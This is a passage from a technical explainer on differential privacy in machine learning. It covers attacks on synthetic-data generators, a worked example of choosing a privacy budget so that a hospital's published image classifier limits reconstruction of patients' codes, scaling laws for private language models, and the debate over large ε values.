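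Six of the methods were differentially private, and the researchers varied ε from 0.1 to 1,000. On a standard census dataset, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 increased the average score of three attacks by 5.7 to 11.4 percentage points, depending on the generator. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by −0.9 to 3.4 points. For example, one attack on MST, a generator that works from noisy counts of how often values occur, scored 16.0% at ε = 0.1, 24.1% at ε = 10 and 25.4% at ε = 1,000. Guessing the most common values scored 10.3%.

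Golob and colleagues attribute the plateau to the generators' limited ability to represent the data. A generator that tracks only simple relationships between fields can't reveal more complicated ones, even with almost no noise. They describe the protection above ε = 10 as "measured, not promised", because DP guarantees almost nothing at such budgets. They also cite earlier work in which membership inference against two of the generators kept improving up to ε = 1,000. Their experiments didn't include generators trained with DP-SGD or language models that generate tables.

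Most of the attacks' success came from patterns in the population. The researchers measured this by attacking both people whose records were in the training data and people from the same population whose records weren't. The table shows the average scores of three attacks for inferring whether someone had a high or low income, after training on 1,000 records.

| Method | People in the data | People not in the data | Gap, in points |
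|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression, which deletes rare records and publishes the rest | 92.8% | 72.8% | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM, a diffusion generator without DP | 86.4% | 72.9% | 13.5 |
| Synthpop, a statistical generator without DP | 73.7% | 72.1% | 1.6 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.2 |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 59.9% | 58.9% | 1.0 |

TabDDPM reveals much more than Synthpop about the people in its training data, though both reveal about the same amount about people outside it. The researchers could not distinguish the gap between these two groups from zero for any of the DP generators, even at ε = 1,000. Those generators may still have memorized a few people, since an average can hide individual cases. In a separate test on a table generated by TabDDPM, the attack scored 3.4 times as high on the most unusual tenth of people as on everyone else.

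These measurements would no longer apply if someone obtained the generator or its internal statistics. Only the DP guarantee would remain.

### The argument over realistic attackers

Ziller and colleagues argue that planning only for the worst case makes developers give up more accuracy than necessary. An attacker whose shortlist contains the target photograph already has it, so reconstructing it would be pointless. Many organisations also train on their own data without letting outsiders change the model or see its gradients. On the loss of accuracy, Modi and colleagues cite results up to 2022 in which private training on CIFAR-10 reached only 60% accuracy at ε ≈ 1 and needed ε ≈ 8 to exceed 80%, compared with over 99% without privacy.

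The objection that a real attacker wouldn't have a shortlist of candidates is convincing for photographs, but not for licence plates or yes-or-no diagnoses, because anyone can list their possible values.

The main argument for worst-case analysis is that nobody can recall a published model, so attackers can keep copies and try new methods for years. Early tests of final models found much less leakage than the theory allowed. *Tighter Privacy Auditing* later used crafted gradients to show that, for a target used at every step, those tests had been too weak. A real attacker may be unable to insert gradients directly, however. Modi and colleagues call measured privacy a "moving target" because attacks can improve, and they don't treat it as a guarantee against future attacks.

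The attacker's knowledge can also grow after the release. If another company later leaks the first two digits of a licence plate, the exact bound for the 100-step run rises from 1.2% to 19%. The theorem still holds, so the developer can recalculate the risk. A figure calculated for an attacker with no prior knowledge can't be updated this way, because its formula has no term for what the attacker knows.

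Assumptions about attackers are safer when the developer can enforce them. Modi and colleagues point out that a developer who computes all the gradients and publishes no checkpoints can restrict outsiders to the final model. A proof that covers this setting can support a lasting promise, provided the checkpoints and gradients stay secret. But developers cannot stop attackers from learning what photographs look like or buying leaked customer records. Ziller and colleagues recommend always reporting their figures with worst-case bounds.

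## Choosing a privacy budget from a tolerated risk

A developer who wants to limit reconstruction can decide what attack success rate is tolerable, then calculate how much noise is needed to stay within it. The value of ε is an output of this calculation.

Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune an image classifier on patients' scans and publish the classifier. The hospital has already released the list of volunteers, but some scans have a four-digit code printed in the corner that unlocks the patient's online account. Software masks most of the codes before training but misses a few, so the hospital assumes that any scan may still contain one.

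### From the tolerated risk to the noise

The hospital first has to make four choices:

- **Unit of privacy.** It keeps one scan per patient, so a record and a patient are the same thing.
- **Baseline.** It assigned the codes at random, so a blind guess succeeds with probability κ = 10⁻⁴.
- **Release.** It will publish the final weights of one model. The bound for DP-SGD also covers an attacker who sees every training step.
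- **Tolerated success rate.** It accepts a limit of γ = 1% on the chance that an attacker names a given patient's code.

The full-batch formula, γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ), can be solved for the noise multiplier:

σ = √T / (Φ⁻¹(γ) − Φ⁻¹(κ)).

1. For κ = 10⁻⁴, Φ⁻¹(κ) is −3.72.
2. For γ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(γ) is −2.33.
3. The difference is 1.39, which is the largest μ the hospital can allow.
4. With T = 100 steps, σ must be at least 10/1.39, or 7.18. The hospital rounds this up to 7.2, because rounding down would break the limit.
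5. The exact conversion from μ-GDP gives an ε of about 6.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵, under the add-or-remove convention.

Starting from ε would have required a third more noise for the same guarantee. The basic bound, κe^ε + δ, stays below 1% only if ε is at most 4.6, which requires a σ of about 9.6.

The 1% limit assumes that only one scan of each patient shows the code and that the hospital publishes only one model. If the hospital trained on three scans of a patient that all showed the code, the limit for that patient would be 67%, and the hospital would have to triple the noise to bring it back to 1%. If it kept to one such scan per patient but published four models trained on the same scans, μ would double and the limit would rise to 17%.

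Whether 1% is tolerable also depends on the number of patients. With 500 patients and one guess at each code, an attacker could get up to five codes right on average, compared with 0.05 by guessing blind. A hospital that considers five too many could set the limit at 0.1%, which lowers the average to at most 0.5.

### An attacker with a shortlist

Suppose an old backup has leaked and the attacker knows that a patient's code is one of ten. With σ = 7.2, the attacker's chance of success is at most 54%. No amount of noise can lower this limit to 1%, because a random guess from the list succeeds 10% of the time. The hospital therefore needs a new tolerance, such as one percentage point above random guessing, which is roughly the increase it accepted before.

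| Attacker's candidates | Tolerated success | Largest μ | σ for 100 steps | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 codes | 0.1% | 0.63 | 15.9 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 codes | 1% | 1.39 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 codes | 10% | 2.44 | 4.1 | 12.8 |
| Ten codes | 11% | 0.055 | 182 | 0.18 |
| Ten codes | 20% | 0.44 | 22.7 | 1.7 |
| Ten codes | 50% | 1.28 | 7.8 | 5.8 |

If the starting chance is 10% rather than 0.01%, the ε that permits an increase of about one percentage point falls from 6.5 to 0.18, and the noise grows 25-fold. This is because shifting a normal distribution moves far more probability past a threshold near its centre than past one in its tail. Adding one point to a chance of 0.01% takes a shift of 1.39 standard deviations, but adding one point to 10% takes a shift of only 0.055.

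A rule based on odds, however, can allow a larger budget for the shortlist than for 10,000 codes. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) have the developer cap an adversary's odds of learning something sensitive and convert the cap to ε. If the hospital applied a similar rule and let the odds triple at most, the attacker's chance of success would be capped at 0.03% for 10,000 codes and 25% for the shortlist. The full-batch formula would then permit an ε of about 1.1 for 10,000 codes and 2.5 for the shortlist. The odds rule is therefore stricter about secrets that are hard to guess, the reverse of a rule about percentage points. The hospital should choose between them according to the harm. If each stolen code does the same damage, the increase in percentage points is the better measure, because it determines how many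 extra codes an attacker can steal.

### What the noise costs

The published experiment closest to the hospital's case is the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning test by Hayes and colleagues, which also used 500 records and 100 full-batch steps. The table combines their accuracy figures with the limits from the formula.

| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Accuracy | Limit, 10,000 codes | Limit, ten codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.88% | 0.03% | 16% |
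| 10 | 89.09% | 4.3% | 76% |
| 100 | 91.27% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| No DP | 93.91% | no limit | no limit |

Raising ε from 1 to 10 adds 27 percentage points of accuracy and still leaves the code with meaningful protection. Raising it further to 100 adds only two more points and removes the protection entirely. The hospital's ε of 6.5 lies between the first two rows, so its accuracy would probably be between 62% and 89% on a task like this one. At the ε of 0.18 that the shortlist requires, accuracy would probably be below 62%.

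These accuracy figures may be optimistic for a hospital because the researchers pretrained the network on ImageNet, whose photographs are much more like those in CIFAR-10 than like medical scans. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) criticises this kind of test because the supposedly public and private datasets overlap, which makes private training look more accurate than it would be on unfamiliar data. When all training is private, accuracy can fall much further. Cyffers cites 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8, compared with around 90% for the best models trained without privacy. Hayes and colleagues also tried a range of learning rates for each privacy budget. A hospital doing the same would have to either tune on public images or count any trials on its patients' scans towards its budget.

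More data can make up for much of the loss. DP-SGD adds the same noise to the sum of the gradients however many patients there are, so with ten times as many patients the average gradient is a tenth as noisy. Hayes and colleagues cite earlier work that reached 94.2% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 by fine-tuning in the same way on a substantially larger training set. By this reasoning, if the hospital had scans from about 12,700 patients instead of 500, it could meet the one-point limit for the shortlist without making its average gradient any noisier.

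### Scaling laws for private language models

Developers of large models use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many small training runs, to predict how well a larger run will perform. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out such laws for training with DP in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, at 18 noise levels. From these runs they estimated the best achievable result for a given privacy budget, amount of computation and number of people, with each person contributing one text sequence.

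Under DP, a developer should use a given amount of computation to train a smaller model on larger batches, because larger batches reduce the effect of the noise. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion under the usual scaling laws. Training with the model size, batch size and number of steps chosen using the new scaling laws for DP took between a fifth and a hundredth of the computation that ordinary settings needed for similar results.

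Extra computation also stops helping at some point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the best result needs about 10²⁰ operations and a model with 114 million parameters, and more computation brings little or no improvement. The developer can then improve the model only by getting data from more people or accepting a larger privacy budget.

A large budget doesn't restore normal training. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of training text to model size behaved more like it did at ε = 1 than without privacy. McKenna and colleagues also calculated that raising ε alone reduces the noise in the average gradient with diminishing returns, while raising ε and the batch size together keeps reducing it.

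Noor and colleagues saw little benefit from a larger budget when they fine-tuned models with about a billion parameters. Raising ε from 3 to 8 increased Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on the sentence-inference test from 46% to 48%, compared with 79% without DP. VaultGemma's accuracy on a news-classification test rose from 82.5% to 83.9%, compared with 90.7% without DP. In such cases, the larger budget weakens the guarantee and adds little accuracy. Developers can check for this by measuring accuracy at several budgets on public data before choosing one.

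McKenna and colleagues estimate that optimally training a billion-parameter model with differential privacy could take data from a billion people, 10²³ operations and an ε of about 10. Without privacy, a similar amount of data would support a model with about 20 billion parameters. Later in 2025, several of the same researchers helped build *VaultGemma*, a billion-parameter model with a smaller ε, though its guarantee applies to each text sequence rather than each person. Cyffers estimates that private language models are about five years behind non-private ones.

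### How much noise membership protection needs

*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* gives the minimum noise for strong membership protection as σ = 1/√(2 ln M) for one epoch of M shuffled batches.

The proof uses a simple attack in which the attacker subtracts the known gradients and divides by the noise level, leaving one number per batch. These numbers are pure noise, except that the target raises one of them by 1/σ. The largest of M pure-noise numbers is typically no more than about √(2 ln M), which is 3.7 for 1,000 batches. If 1/σ is larger than that, the target's batch tends to stand out, and the attacker can detect it by checking whether the largest number is suspiciously high. In that case, for 1,000 batches, the paper's bound implies that the best test's false-alarm and miss rates add up to at most about 55%, compared with 100% for random guessing.

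The researchers then trained models with the threshold noise. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 25 epochs in batches of 128, the noise reduced accuracy from 82.2% to 43.4%. The classifier's ε was at least 19.5 after one epoch and at least 219 after 25, so even this much noise gave no useful guarantee against membership inference. With batches of 512, accuracy fell less, from 79.5% to 61.9%.

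These figures probably overstate the unavoidable loss. The researchers chose the learning rate and other optimiser settings for training without noise and kept them when they added it, because they aimed to show that the threshold noise is already harmful, not to reach the best accuracy. Hayes and colleagues reached 89% at ε = 10 with full batches and a pretrained network, which shows how much the method matters. The researchers attribute the limitation to the worst-case attacker in the definition, who sees every noisy update, and suggest that weaker definitions or different algorithms might avoid it.

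The same training run also shows why some researchers defend large budgets. After 25 epochs, ρ is about 149 and the membership guarantee is practically gone. The entropy bound still guarantees a relative error of at least 91% in reconstructing a Gaussian record with 3,072 independent directions. But there is no useful limit on reconstructing a four-digit code or an image with only ten effective dimensions.

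### The argument over large budgets

Cyffers argues that a DP guarantee with a large ε is better than a defence with no guarantee. Post-processing and composition hold at any ε, so the developer can still calculate what happens when attacks improve or the data are used again. A defence that has only survived the known attacks has neither property. Cyffers's example is InstaHide, a defence whose privacy guarantees were still promoted after researchers showed that the data could be fully reconstructed. People who propose such defences often leave it to others to prove that they fail, and Cyffers wants the burden of proof to fall on the proposers instead.

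This view has some experimental support. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation in which DP training with budgets well above 1,000 could outperform other heuristic defences against membership attacks. Their own result is that the budget should be judged against the effective dimension of the data, and they present it as a theoretical basis for using large budgets when membership isn't sensitive.

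A large ε can also sound worse than it is. In one of Cyffers's examples, people report which of 3,790 emojis they use through randomised response. Reporting the true emoji 75% of the time requires an ε of about 9.3, while the same accuracy on a yes-or-no question requires only 1.1. ε also depends on what an observer can see. If 10,000 people each add enough noise to their own updates for a local ε of 100, the combined result has an ε of about 1 against someone who sees only the total.

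Critics reply that a guarantee with a large ε can formally hold and still mean very little. *Differential Privacy* (2014), an economic analysis of how to choose ε, points out that with ε = 20 the definition caps an event's probability only if its probability on the neighbouring dataset is about two in a billion or less. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) argues that large budgets don't fit the concept of DP. It quotes the developers of DP, who warned that reasoning about what the guarantee means "becomes unsound when ε is large" and that large values can allow "a form of privacy theatre".

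Reconstruction bounds partly answer this objection, because they give a large ε a definite meaning for a particular secret. But they can make weak protection look strong. Under the hospital model's 1% limit for the code, an attacker who thinks a yes-or-no diagnosis is equally likely either way could still guess it correctly up to 92% of the time. A membership test with a 1% false-alarm rate could detect a patient up to 17% of the time. The hospital can ignore the membership risk because participation is public, but if the diagnosis is secret, it needs to consider the 92% figure as well as the code's 1% limit.

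Guerra-Balboa and colleagues would set the noise by reconstruction advantage rather than reconstruction robustness, so that side information and population patterns don't distort the result. The two approaches largely agree for a random code that nothing else in the data predicts, but the hospital would do better to use reconstruction advantage for a diagnosis.

Cyffers shares some of the critics' concerns. The paper warns of "privacy-washing" and cites Apple's first use of DP, which advertised a budget of 1 but allowed 16 per day. It advises developers who can't achieve a small budget to check first whether the accounting is tight and whether another algorithm would do better. If neither helps, they can still train with a high ε, but they shouldn't claim a full privacy guarantee. Some tasks can't be made private at all, because the model is meant to predict the same information that needs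 protecting.

A large budget is therefore easiest to justify when the secret is hard to guess, the classifier doesn't need it, and the alternative is to train with no guarantee, as with the hospital's code. It is much harder to justify for a diagnosis that the classifier is supposed to predict.

Cyffers's advice on reporting privacy guarantees is less convincing for reconstruction, because the same ε can mean different reconstruction risks. Cyffers recommends converting every guarantee to (ε, δ) so that people can compare them, and considers a slightly loose conversion harmless because only the order of magnitude matters. A developer who makes a claim about reconstruction should also publish the training settings.

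### Wording the guarantee

The hospital could defend the following statement:

> We fine-tuned the last layer of a public classifier on one scan from each of 500 patients, using DP-SGD with 100 full-batch steps and a noise multiplier of 7.2. This gives (6.5, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy under the add-or-remove convention, with one patient's scan as the unit. Suppose an attacker sees every training step and knows all the data except one patient's code, which is equally likely to be any of 10,000 values. The attacker then has at most a 1% chance of guessing the code, compared with 0.01% without the model. This limit does not apply to diagnoses or to attackers who have narrowed down the possible codes, and we do not promise to hide who took part.

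Anyone can check the 1% using the noise multiplier, the number of steps and the 10,000 codes. The statement also shows when the hospital would have to recalculate, for example if it added a second scan of the same patient or some of the codes leaked.

The hospital could not defend this shorter version:

> Our model is differentially private, so no attacker has more than a 1% chance of recovering a patient's code.

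The claim is false without an assumption it leaves out, that the attacker considers all 10,000 codes equally likely. An attacker with a shortlist of ten codes has a 10% chance of picking the right one without looking at the model. With access to the model, that chance can rise to up to 54% at the hospital's noise level.
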